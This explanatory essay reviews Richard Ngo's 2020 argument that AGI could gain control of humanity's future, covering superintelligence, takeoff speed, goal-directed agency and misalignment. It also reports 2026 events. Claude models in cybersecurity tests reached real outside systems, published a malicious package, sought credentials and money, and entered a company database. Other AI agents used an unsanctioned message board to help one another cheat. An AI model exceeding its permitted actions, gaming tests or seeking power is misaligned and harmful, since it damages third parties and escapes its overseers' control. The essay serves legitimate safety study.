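# AGI Safety from First Principles: Richard Ngo's 2020 Case for AGI Risk

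## What is the report, and why does it expect AI to surpass humans?

*AGI safety from first principles* is a report of about 15,000 words by Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher. He posted it in six parts in September and October 2020 on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to make advanced AI systems do what people want. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which roughly means AI that can match humans across a wide range of tasks. Ngo set out to make the strongest case he could that building AGI might pose an existential threat, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or to its whole long-term future.

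Accounts of the report usually place Ngo at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. He presumably wrote most of it while employed there and published it as he was leaving. The Org's *Richard Ngo*, an entry on a site of organisation charts, lists him as a research engineer at DeepMind from October 2018 to September 2020, and Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, put him on its AGI safety team. The second part of the report, *AGI safety from first principles: superintelligence*, went up on 28 September 2020, and in the last part Ngo mentions that he has recently left full-time technical safety work for a PhD. He had come to think that examining the field's core arguments was more valuable and more neglected than the technical research. His PhD, at Cambridge, was about how far the development of AI resembles the evolution of human intelligence, a comparison he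 relies on throughout the report.

Ngo was dissatisfied with the existing arguments for worrying about AGI. In the introduction to *AGI safety from first principles*, he writes that early work tends to be less relevant to modern machine learning, and that later work is scattered and brief. Early discussions of self-improvement, for instance, were mostly about a single AI rewriting its own source code, which poorly describes systems that get their abilities from training. Ngo began by summarising other people's arguments and ended up with something closer to his own view. He wrote mainly for people who know the basics of machine learning, though he expected lay readers to follow most of it.

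Developers create a modern AI system by training a neural network, rather than by writing out rules for the system to follow. A neural network is a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, an automatic procedure changes the weights little by little so that the system scores better on a measure called the objective function. In reinforcement learning, the system acts in an environment, such as a video game, and a reward function scores the results, so that training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A language model trains on text by predicting the next word over and over. OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 were the prominent language models when Ngo was writing.

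### The second species argument

Humans control the Earth to a greater extent than any other species because intelligence lets them coordinate large societies and use advanced technology. If AIs become better than humans at the tasks that maintain this control, and do not want to obey, humanity could end up as only the second most powerful "species" on the planet. Ngo calls this the second species argument. (Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls it the gorilla problem, after the animals whose fate now depends on ours.) Ngo breaks it into four premises. Without a concerted effort to prevent it, he claims, there is a significant chance that:

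1. People will build AIs much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will be misaligned with ours, so that they aim for outcomes people would not want.
4. The development of such AIs would lead to them gaining control of humanity's future.

The middle four parts of *AGI safety from first principles* cover these premises in turn. In the closing part, Ngo says he is most confident in superintelligence, then in AIs gaining control, then in misalignment, and least in AIs having large-scale goals. Each judgement assumes that the premises earlier in the argument are true, so his fairly high confidence that AIs would gain control applies only to AIs that are already superintelligent, goal-directed and misaligned.

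Ngo attaches no numbers to the ranking, but invented ones show how it works. Suppose the chance of superintelligence is 0.9; given that, the chance of large-scale goals is 0.5; given both, the chance of misalignment is 0.6; and given all of that, the chance of AIs gaining control is 0.7. The chance that the whole argument holds is the product:

P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3) = 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 ≈ 0.19

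Each of the four premises looks at least as likely as not, but together they give the conclusion less than a one in five chance. With these figures, certainty about superintelligence would raise the overall probability only to 0.21, while increasing the figure for large-scale goals to 0.9 would raise it to 0.34. Someone who wants to dispute Ngo's conclusion therefore has more to gain from questioning the premise about goals than the one about intelligence.

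Ngo notes that many AI researchers expect AGI this century, but his argument does not depend on when it arrives. (In 2022, when pressed for a date, he deferred to a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, with a median of around 2045 or 2050.) He sets aside misuse, such as using AI to develop weapons, and harms from structural change, such as an advantage for attackers in cybersecurity or a greater concentration of economic power. He does not dismiss these risks, but he thought few people had investigated how structural changes would lead to long-term harm, and he was inclined to give such arguments little credence until someone did.

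### Task-based and generalisation-based AI

The case for superintelligence starts from DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg's definition of intelligence as the ability to do well on a broad range of cognitive tasks. Ngo says an AI could gain this ability in two ways. In the task-based approach, developers optimise a system for each task separately. He compares this to electricity, a powerful and general technology that still needs a new design for every application. The StarCraft, Dota and Go systems of the time were built this way. In the generalisation-based approach, an AI handles new tasks with little or no specific training by drawing on its experience with other tasks. His example is GPT-2, which OpenAI trained only to predict the next word and which then achieved the best results to date on several other language tasks.

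He treats these as two ends of a spectrum, because the boundary between one task and another is somewhat arbitrary. For example, AlphaZero, a DeepMind system for board games, trained by playing against itself and then played against humans with different styles. This could be seen as a single task or as a small degree of generalisation.

Ngo expected the task-based approach to work well on many tasks where data is plentiful. He was confident that it would produce superhuman self-driving cars well before the other approach did, and thought it might automate most of the tasks in medicine, law and mathematics. He expected it to struggle with jobs like running a company. A CEO sets strategy, chooses whom to hire and writes speeches, and each of these depends on the industry, the firm's culture, its competitors, its government and how all of them will change over decades. No one can simulate this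 well enough to generate training data. There are also few CEOs to learn from, and reinforcement learning often needs billions of steps even for much simpler tasks. Ngo was sceptical of the argument by Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford, that task-based systems would scale up to superhuman performance on a range of complex tasks. He expected that, long before anyone managed to train an AI directly as a CEO, developers would find that skills AIs had learned on other tasks with plenty of data carried over to the job.

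Ngo cites humans as evidence that skills can carry over to very different tasks. People developed their skills through evolution and childhood, on tasks quite unlike the jobs they now do, and those skills, above all abstraction, turned out to be general. Some peculiarity of human history, such as a social arms race among our ancestors, may have been essential to this, but Ngo argues that developers could recreate most such features in artificial training environments. He doubts that intelligence depends on quantum effects in neurons, because the brain is too messy for them to matter.

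Ngo later published many of his colleagues' comments on the draft in *Commentary on AGI Safety from First Principles*. In one, Adam Gleave, a machine learning researcher, raised the possibility of narrow AIs that quickly train other narrow AIs. If a system could produce a specialist for each new task on demand, perhaps no single AI would need to generalise. The CEO example suggests a problem with this, because training a specialist CEO requires data on running companies, and there is hardly any. A training system that could manage with so little data would itself be generalising. Gleave's scenario therefore still seems to require general ability, but in the system that trains the specialists rather than in the specialists themselves, a difference that matters for safety.

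Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, objected to treating intelligence as one-dimensional. If an AI is far better than people at proving theorems but far worse at running a meeting, it is unclear what "more intelligent than humans" means. Ngo discussed this question in an interview with Daniel Filan (2022), *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*. He called the single scale a good first approximation and borrowed a joke from a parody paper about "supersized machines" that height, width and weight are different dimensions of size, yet some machines are plainly bigger than people. He also hoped for a more precise concept in time, and pointed out that the industrial revolution began before anyone had a precise concept of energy. The approximation seems right for an AI that is ahead of people at nearly everything. It helps less when an AI is ahead on only half of tasks, which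 makes it harder to say when AI has reached human level. Ngo later needs that date to measure how fast AI advances.

Six years on, the generalisation-based approach has mostly prevailed. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute finds that AI systems are competitive with human experts, or better than them, in an increasing number of domains, and considers it plausible that this trend will lead to AGI in the coming years. Specialised systems survive where the output isn't text. Google DeepMind's *Gemini* page lists separate models for video, music, interactive worlds and robotics alongside the company's general ones. Ngo himself conceded something to the task-based approach in 2021. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, a document from his debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, he starts from the observation that AIs far less general than people expected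 had solved a number of AI's "grand challenges", including chess. Developers also now train their general models on many coding and mathematics problems, so success in those fields does not show how well the models would do without such data, and the job of a CEO remains the better test of generalisation.

### From human level to superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence*, defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Ngo takes "greatly" to mean that the AI does better than all of humanity could by coordinating globally without help from other advanced AIs. He thinks it is hard to deny that such an AI is possible in principle, because the human brain works under limits that would constrain an AI much less.

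One limit is speed, since transistors pass signals about four million times faster than neurons do. If thinking sped up by the same factor, a year of thought would take eight seconds. Ngo makes the weaker claim that an AI might do in minutes or hours the thinking that takes a human years or decades. Some caution is warranted because a thought may need many more signals in one kind of machine than in another. Another limit is size, and Ngo sees no reason why a neural network could not be several orders of magnitude larger than a brain. Evolution has also had little time to select for skills such as mathematical reasoning, so there should be easy improvements left.

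Ngo expects the factors that drive AI progress today to carry it beyond human level: more computing power, better algorithms and better data. He adds three others that matter more as AIs become more capable.

First, a trained AI is easy to replicate, and running a copy costs far less than training the original. Today copying lets one AI do the same work in many places. An AGI could also split a hard problem into parts and hand them to its copies, as people do in an organisation, so the group could do what the original could not. Following Bostrom, Ngo calls such a group a collective AGI, and he thinks superintelligence will take this form by default. In 2022, though, he told Filan that a single large system may be more efficient than many separate ones, because training works best when it shapes all the parts of one system together.

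The members of the group could also learn from one another. Ngo calls this cultural learning and credits it with the rise of human civilisation over the last ten thousand years. He sees little reason to think that humans have reached the peak of this ability. An AGI's advantage over a person in learning from others might be much larger than a person's advantage over a chimpanzee. When a forum reader had trouble seeing the point of this part, Ngo explained that humans became smart through cultural evolution and that standard AI safety arguments leave this out.

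The remaining factor is recursive improvement, in which AGIs improve the training of their successors, which improve the training of theirs, and so on. Earlier writers had usually spoken of recursive *self*-improvement, with one AI editing its own code. Ngo drops the "self" for several reasons. Because AIs are so easy to copy, there is no real difference between an AI improving itself and an AI building a successor much like it. Almost all the work of making a neural network intelligent also happens in training, so an AGI that tried to improve itself by changing its weights directly would be like a surgeon trying to make a patient smarter. It would do better to change its design or training regime and then train again, which is how people make new AIs now. Finally, he sees little use in a definition that excludes cases where humans still contribute a small part of the thinking.

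An AGI that quickly invents better algorithms may still have to wait for the computing power to retrain, and retraining could change its goals. Ngo finds this somewhat reassuring, because a misaligned AGI would have to solve many of the problems that safety researchers are working on before it could safely retrain itself. That gives the rest of the world a chance to solve them first. One reader on the forum objected that an AGI's wanting a solution doesn't make the solution easier for humans to find. Another pointed out that an AGI might not care whether its goals survive. The first objection partly misses Ngo's point, which is that humans might solve the problems before the AGI does. The second is harder to answer, because an AGI that didn't care about keeping its goals would have no reason to solve these problems before retraining.

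### How fast would the change be?

Ngo uses "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from human-level intelligence to superintelligence. A shorter takeoff gives people less time to react, and some precedents suggest a short one. DeepMind's AlphaGo and AlphaStar and OpenAI's Dota system each took a long time to develop, then went rapidly from top-amateur to superhuman play. Human ancestors needed only a few million years to become much more intelligent than chimpanzees.

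In the long run, Ngo argues in the part of *AGI safety from first principles* on control, the important question is what happens once AIs do most of the research. Suppose an AGI's intelligence rises by some amount δ. Will the best successor it can build improve by more than δ, or by less? Say that each gain is r times the one before. The gains are then δ, rδ, r²δ and so on. If r is below 1, they add up to no more than δ/(1 − r), and for r = 0.8 that ceiling is 5δ. If r is above 1, there is no ceiling. With the invented ratios 0.8 and 1.2, the total gain grows as follows, counting the original δ as the first round:

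| Rounds | Total gain, r = 0.8 | Total gain, r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0δ | 1.0δ |
| 5 | 3.4δ | 7.4δ |
| 10 | 4.5δ | 26δ |
| 20 | 4.9δ | 187δ |

A modest difference in the ratio determines whether the process dies out or runs away. But the sum does not include time. If every round needs a training run of several months, even the runaway case takes years.

Ngo cites an argument by Yudkowsky that the ratio is above 1. Getting from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take exponentially more evolution than the step before, so intelligence does not seem to become drastically harder to improve. Humans benefited from farming, science and computers but could not use those gains to make their brains bigger or faster. An AI could use its gains that way, so its growth should be much steeper than ours. Ngo considers this a strong argument that progress will eventually become much faster.

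Max Daniel, another of the draft's readers, argued that ideas get harder to find. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, so each further advance takes more effort than the last. In the δ test, this means that r falls over time, so a ratio that starts at 1.2 may not stay there. Ngo's published view is compatible with this. He is much more confident that the speed-up will come than about when, and he allows that the feedback might make little difference until AGIs are already superintelligent, in which case takeoff as he defines it would be slow.

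He also reports several arguments against a sudden jump in ability before AI has transformed the world. Many competing researchers will be trying to build general abilities into their AIs and will gradually get better at it, so no one is likely to find a single easy trick that everyone else has overlooked. The supply of computing power grows fairly continuously. Technology has mostly advanced without jumps, and chess programs improved steadily for decades. Ngo says these arguments are compatible with continuous progress that keeps getting faster.

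Human evolution looks like a counterexample, since our ancestors did leap ahead. Ngo suggests that culture was the easy trick for humans. In 2021 he told Yudkowsky that this had made him less inclined to expect AIs to repeat the leap, because the sharp cultural shift would not be present when people train AIs. Yudkowsky answered that a developer can run more and more of an AI, whereas human brains do not scale up or join together. His reply is reasonable, but steady growth in the hardware supply is one of the reasons to expect no jump.

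Ngo said in reply to a comment on the draft that he did not want his case to depend on a very fast takeoff. By 2022 he expected a noticeable ramp-up, but found it hard to say whether it would last more than a couple of years. He worried that it might end before governments or the field of machine learning could change direction.

### AI research by AI in 2026

People can now partly check Ngo's prediction that AIs would take over AI research. One benchmark, CORE-Bench, gives an AI the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems managed this about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the benchmark fifteen months later. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has also compared Claude's choice of next step with its own researchers' choices at difficult points in real projects. The Next Web's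 *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes an index of how much of its AI research and development AI performs. Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports the main figure. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Staff drew about 15,000 research tasks from internal work records and messages and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels. Claude then investigated how people at the company carry out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the AI's share on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. In February 2026 Claude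 led less than 1% of the work. By August it led 26% and was at least collaborating on more than 90%, but it did none of the work fully autonomously. The rise from less than 1% to 26% in six months is striking even if one distrusts a Claude model's grading of Claude.

Google DeepMind's findings a month later seem quite different. Its safety report on a new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and says that some components are being automated while humans remain involved. At the end of November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He was speaking to the *Financial Times* after four Gemini 4 models had come out in five weeks,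 as Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*. He did not claim that the process runs without people.

Part of the conflict is about what each company measures. Anthropic looks at who leads each task, while DeepMind's report is about the overall pace of research. Who leads the tasks can change a lot while the overall pace changes little. If 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74), and less if it had to wait for computing power. The conflict is also partly about what "recursive self-improvement" means. Anthropic reserves the term for AI that develops its successor entirely on its own, which no one has yet. Kavukcuoglu used it for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug the next model. That is close to Ngo's recursive improvement, which allows for human involvement, and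 in Ngo's sense both companies are already doing it.

They are doing this earlier than Ngo's definition of takeoff would suggest. A forum reader asked why takeoff should be measured from human level and not from when AI is, say, half as capable as a human. That question looks stronger now than it did then, because much of the acceleration could happen before anyone agrees that AGI has arrived. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes an Anthropic scenario in which AI improves itself without human help and only computing power limits the pace. Ngo named the same bottleneck in 2020. Neither company's figures give the ratio in his δ test, which would require measuring how much each generation of models adds to the next and whether that amount is growing.

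## Would such AIs have goals of their own?

Ngo is least sure of his second premise, that such AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals. The end of *AGI safety from first principles* gives two reasons to believe it: many training environments reinforce goal-directed behaviour, and some of the goals AIs learn there will later grow in scope.

Whether AIs would have goals matters because agents with goals might seek power. Ngo describes three ways AIs might end up with too much power. They might pursue it as a means to other goals, want it for its own sake, or get it without aiming at it, for instance because people hand it to them. He calls AIs that pursue power, whether as a means or as an end, "influence-seeking", a term he borrows from the safety researcher Paul Christiano. He mostly sets aside power that AIs get without trying.

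Most of the debate has been about power as a means to other goals. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate goals help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Whatever an agent ultimately wants, it will usually do better if it survives, gathers resources, develops technology and improves itself.

Ngo accepts the instrumental convergence thesis but thinks it leads to dangerous influence-seeking only in agents with two traits. Their final goals must be large enough for power to be useful, and they must keep pursuing intermediate goals such as gaining power even when this leads to extreme outcomes. He calls this set of traits goal-directed agency. It seems natural to expect it of AIs because people do something similar when they earn and save money. But evolution also gave people a direct drive towards power, so it's hard to know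 how much of our influence-seeking comes from reasoning about distant goals. Humanity conquered the world through many individuals inventing slightly better tools or exploring slightly further, without anyone having to plan over centuries. A superintelligent AI might be even less focused on large-scale goals than we are. It might care about following certain rules, or only about small things, or it might carry out instructions as a calculator does, without wanting anything.

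### What it means to have a goal

Ngo separates an AI's design objective, which is what developers selected it to do well at, from the goals of the AI itself. Evolution gave insects the instincts to maintain complex societies, but no insect has to understand the society. He thought the StarCraft and Dota systems of the time were probably similar: good at winning, without any grasp of what winning was. An AI could even trade shares so well that it accumulated great power, without having power as a goal. (Where an AI does have goals and they differ from its training objective, researchers speak of inner misalignment.)

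He considers three existing accounts of what it is for a system to have a goal, and rejects all of them. The oldest is expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Ngo's complaint is that practically any behaviour fits this description. To see why, take any system and define

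U(h) = 1 if history h contains exactly what the system does, and 0 otherwise.

The system scores 1, and nothing else it could have done would score higher. By this standard, even a toaster that sits unused all day maximises a utility function, one that assigns the highest score to sitting unused. So we can't predict anything about what an AGI will do just from knowing that it maximises a utility function.

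The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance treats a system as having beliefs and desires whenever this helps predict its behavior. Ngo thinks this works for people and familiar objects because we already know roughly which goals to expect, but we don't know this about a neural network with a trillion weights. Both accounts also have trouble with systems that try to achieve something and do it badly, so he wants a definition based on how a system thinks.

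Evan Hubinger and colleagues had defined an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. A mesa-optimiser is an optimiser produced by training. Ngo found this definition promising, but he doubted that anyone could say what a human brain represents explicitly. The definition also puts planners like us in the same class as gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights.

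Adam Gleave disliked it for another reason. In comments that Ngo published, Gleave imagined a table listing a mesa-optimiser's output for every possible input. The table would behave identically, including betraying its users, yet it wouldn't count as an optimiser. Ngo replied that such extreme cases mislead intuition, and that behaviour alone is hard to interpret. An AI may behave well in a new environment only because it has worked out that it must do so to survive. That seems right, and it is a good reason to care about what happens inside a system even without a precise definition.

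### The dispute over utility functions

Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, objected to the claim that utility functions don't constrain our expectations about how an agent will behave. He expected an older argument by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro to hold, which says that goal-seeking AIs will develop drives such as self-preservation. Shlegeris changed his mind after Ben Garfinkel answered that an agent can maximise a utility function without behaving that way. Garfinkel argued that even if most possible utility functions would reward gathering resources without limit, this tells us little about the AIs people will build, just as we learn little about real cars from the fact that most possible car designs lack a working steering wheel.

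Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety work, was not fully persuaded. He compared two programs. A bitcoin miner adds a number to its input, scrambles the result with a function called SHA-256, and repeats this with different numbers until the output is below a threshold. A simple hasher applies SHA-256 ten times and stops. The miner is obviously optimising something. One could also invent a silly utility function for the hasher, such as a preference for stopping after ten rounds. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, agreed that the programs differ but asked why we should expect AGIs to resemble the miner. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem can't establish that they will. Tallinn accepted this, and thought that AlphaZero resembled the miner and GPT-3 resembled the hasher.

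Matthew Graves offered a version of the argument that holds up. People can build planes of any shape, but aerodynamics determines which ones stay in the air. Similarly, an AI can have any goal, but if developers want one that works, certain drives will by default make it work better. Ngo restated this as a claim about training and said that whether it holds depends on how the AI is trained. If an AGI is trained in a simulated world full of competitors, the pressure towards agency is almost certain. If it learns language, then mathematics, then other kinds of information processing, the pressure could be very weak. For a single agent rewarded for building interesting things, he thought either outcome was possible. He also suspected that making an AI agentic might be nearly as hard as making it intelligent, in which case slight pressure would not be enough.

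This moves the question from the mathematics of preferences to the facts about how developers train AIs, where evidence can settle it.

### Six traits

Ngo's own account breaks goal-directedness into six abilities:

1. Self-awareness: the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
2. Planning: it considers a wide range of possible sequences of behaviour, including long ones.
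3. Consequentialism: it chooses among plans by the value of their outcomes.
4. Scale: its choices are sensitive to effects over large distances and long periods.
5. Coherence: it is internally unified behind the plan it judges best.
6. Flexibility: it adapts its plans as circumstances change.

An AI can have each trait to a different degree. A very capable physics model might have no representation of itself. A question-answering system might plan only in a fixed pattern, solving one subproblem after another. People often don't fully have these traits either, because they follow moral rules, act on habit and want incompatible things. Ngo thinks a calculator probably has none of the traits. A GPS navigator is consequentialist to a limited extent, because it reroutes drivers around congestion, and it may have a little of some other traits.

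One forum reader pointed out that a system which ranks plans by their outcomes still needs a criterion for ranking them, which raises the question about explicit objectives again. Ngo agreed that much remained to be clarified. He also explained that a coherent agent doesn't have to keep one goal forever, but does have to keep it for more than a few minutes. An agent can have all six traits to a high degree and still be harmless if it wants to remain subordinate to humans.

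### Does training produce agency?

Ngo's central claim is that agency is a set of abilities that an AI will acquire only if training selects for them, rather than something that simply emerges from intelligence. He could imagine language models with none of the six traits improving until they answered questions that no human can, much as the human visual system does sophisticated work without pursuing goals.

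He supports this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that skills that seem hard to people are often easy for AIs, and vice versa. Scientific research might then be easier to automate than goals and desires, which evolution built into us much earlier. Shlegeris found the paradox "extremely uncompelling" and thought it depended on which tasks one picked. Shah thought it applied mostly to older systems with hand-written rules. He pointed out that it is far easier to get a neural network to make a simple simulated animal run than to play Go well. Gleave defended the paradox with a harder task, asking whether it is easier to make a robot dog hunt or to make a program play Go.

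Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the draft's readers, doubted that a system built only to predict would stay passive. If evolution selected an AI for accurate prediction and gave it some way to act, he expected it to hide in a dark hole, where everything is predictable, and with more selection to take over the world and make it simple. Ngo replied that even if a takeover would improve the AI's predictions, training would still have to give it the motives and skills to take over, although it couldn't do so during training. An AI that only ever reads the internet might learn to want to understand the world, which gives it no reason to control anything.

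Ngo also gives good arguments for expecting AGIs to have goals of their own. Humans became intelligent by pursuing goals in an open-ended environment. If developers train AIs in rich simulated worlds, those that plan far ahead will tend to do better, and competition with other agents should strengthen the effect, though interaction can also have unexpected results, such as altruism in humans. If several routes lead to AGI, companies will favour the more agentic ones for commercial reasons, because an assistant that works out how to achieve what its user wants is more useful than one that only answers questions accurately. Once an AI can modify itself, it will have a reason to become more agentic still, because that would help it achieve whatever goals it has. Ngo thought most safety researchers would rather build less agentic AGIs first and use them to help align the more agentic ones.

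### From small goals to large ones

No one can train an AI on tasks that last for decades and affect the whole world, so training will not directly select for goals on that scale. Ngo expects some AI goals to grow in scale anyway, because some human goals did. Humans evolved in small groups, but some now devote their lives to influencing the whole world or the next few centuries.

Ngo suggests that agents' goals can grow in scale because agents state them in terms of concepts, which can extend to new cases. Suppose evolution favoured people who became the most important person in their tribe, and one of them learns that there are a million tribes. That person might still want to be the most important member of the tribe, or might now want to be the most important person anywhere. Kokotajlo commented that selection in the old environment could not have distinguished the two goals, but that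 the second is simpler and so perhaps more likely. An AI rewarded for gathering resources in a simulation might similarly learn to want as many resources as possible. Developers will also deliberately encourage larger-scale goals, since an AI that runs a company has to care about results years away.

A group of AIs could also have a large-scale goal. Ngo sees no reason why a single neural network must have all six traits. A group trained to cooperate might be a goal-directed agent even if none of its members was very agentic, and specialists might be safer to use separately than together. Competition in training would make a group less coherent, but it would also teach the members to seek influence over one another. AIs with misaligned goals would have a reason to combine against humans, and could do so in some ways that people can't, such as by sending a possible ally a copy of themselves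 to inspect. According to Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate test environments used an unsanctioned message board in July 2026 to help one another cheat.

### The Riemann hypothesis example

A forum reader was surprised that Ngo hadn't discussed one of Bostrom's best-known examples. In it, an AI's final goal is to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. To do this, the AI turns the solar system into computing hardware, including the atoms of the people who wanted the answer. LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* tentatively traces the idea to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. The example seems to show that even a modest goal can lead an AI to seek unlimited power.

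Ngo replied that the example leaves out the most important part, what it means to "give" an AI a goal. Developers can only reward behaviour. If an AI is rewarded for each mathematics problem it solves, and never has a chance to seize computers during training, it might learn to solve problems by any means possible or to solve them by thinking. Only the first would be a large-scale goal in his sense. He conceded that "large-scale" was perhaps a bad term, because how the agent thinks about the goal also matters. For example, someone who wants to put a cup on a table would give up if doing so first required bringing about world peace. Ngo thinks this has little to do with good values, and that ordinary concepts don't extend to such cases. He could imagine AIs developing either kind of goal, but found the limited kind more natural for tasks like solving a particular problem.

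The reader objected that nobody trained humans to launch rockets either, and that relying on an AI's common sense assumes the AI is already aligned. Ngo answered that AIs may need common sense to do well in training, since following instructions requires knowing what people mean. Another reader thought the two AIs have the same goal and differ in how agentic they are. If so, making an AI more agentic could make it dangerous without changing its goal.

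On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). According to Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, it came from patient prompting of an unreleased model. Alpöge wrote in his announcement, quoted by Borretti (2026) in *Re: Riemann*, that he steered the work towards combining two ideas from a simpler setting and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

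Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) recalled Bostrom's example. Other writers drew opposite lessons from the proof. Snider's *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (2026) argued that superhuman research had arrived before broad autonomy in the real world, and without broad desires to act there. A commenter asked how research of this kind differs from autonomy, which is a fair question, since Snider also praises Claude for working unsupervised for weeks. Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), expected the methods to carry over to anything that can be tested, including improving AI. He compared the proof to a private company announcing a million tons of partly enriched uranium. Williams thought the ability might not extend far beyond mathematics and coding.

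Yudkowsky and Williams disagree about capability, while Bostrom's example is about goals. The proof shows that an AI can do most of the work on this problem without seizing anything, which fits Ngo's guess that such tasks usually come with limits. But Bostrom was describing a superintelligent agent whose final goal was the answer, and there is no evidence that Claude had such a goal. Claude also managed with the computing power it was given. An AI would be tempted to take more when it couldn't finish a task by the permitted means.

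### Agents in 2026

In the comments on Moravec's paradox, Ngo wrote that he "would still be surprised" by a language model that was good at code and mathematics before there was agentic AGI, though the paradox made him less so. Taken literally, this has happened, because Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis while people still disagreed about whether AGI existed. But developers train the models that do such work by reinforcement learning on tasks in which they act, such as writing software or operating mock websites, so these models are not the passive question-answerers he had in mind. Today's agents therefore support both his claim that agency needs selection and his prediction that developers would select for it.

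A decision that Anthropic described in September 2026 illustrates the economic pressure. The company had trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5. It trained one partly on impossible tasks, where the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. It trained the other without these tasks and penalized it for asking unnecessary questions. Anthropic released the second version because employees found it much more usable, but now considers leaving out the impossible tasks a mistake.

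It had been investigating four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Each test asked a model to find a hidden piece of text on a target machine. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. The models worked for 10 to 34 hours per run. Mythos 5 set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. To publish it, the model needed an email address, and to get an email address it needed a phone number. It tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to buy the number. When this failed, it found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

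Anthropic found two kinds of misalignment. The models were reckless, continuing the task even when this could cause harm, and they were biased in interpreting evidence that the internet was real. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident with stronger hints that it was not in a simulation, its behaviour barely changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other models were easier to stop. Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was allowed, and it attacked much less often when researchers added clues that the attack was not allowed.

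By Ngo's six traits, Mythos 5 was far more agentic in this incident than a GPS navigator, except perhaps in scale:

| Trait | GPS navigator | Claude Mythos 5 in the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Tracks the car, but not its own effect on traffic | Reasoned about whether its actions had real effects, often wrongly |
| Planning | Compares routes | Linked many different steps over at least ten hours |
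| Consequentialism | Prefers faster routes | Chose steps that would help it finish the exercise |
| Scale | One journey | One exercise |
| Coherence | Has only one job | Kept to the same task throughout |
| Flexibility | Reroutes around congestion | Found another email service when it could not buy a phone number |

Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight. These findings deserve some caution, because Anthropic was investigating its own models and a model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what drives its behavior. Still, the details fit a model pursuing its assigned task much better than one pursuing a large-scale goal. Mythos 5 looked for money because it needed a phone number, and there is no sign that it sought money for any other purpose.

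This is instrumental convergence on a small scale, and it challenges Ngo's restriction. A person who found that finishing an exercise required attacking strangers' computers would normally give up, as with the cup and the table. Mythos 5 carried on and did real harm without any large-scale goal. A large-scale goal could also come from the assignment. An equally persistent AI asked to run a company for ten years would have one from the first day, even if none of its goals had grown during training.

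## Why might those goals conflict with ours, and could such AIs take control?

An AI with large-scale goals is a threat only if it is pursuing something other than what people want, and Ngo's third premise is that it might well be. He borrows Paul Christiano's modest standard for success, intent alignment, under which an AI is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. More ambitious definitions would have AIs adopt a particular moral theory, or whatever a global democratic process decided. Ngo thinks these tie the technical problem to ethical and political ones, which makes it harder to see clearly. He calls an AI misaligned with a person if that person, knowing what the AI was trying to do, would want it not to.

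The standard concerns what an AI is trying to do, so it leaves out honest mistakes. Ngo expects AGIs to understand instructions very well, since they will learn from human data and will need to understand people to act competently. In many older stories about dangerous AI, by contrast, a machine takes an instruction too literally. Ngo's main worry is that AGIs will understand what we want and not care, because training gave them other motivations. Some psychopaths show that this is possible. Morality doesn't motivate them, but they know that it motivates other people and use this knowledge to manipulate them.

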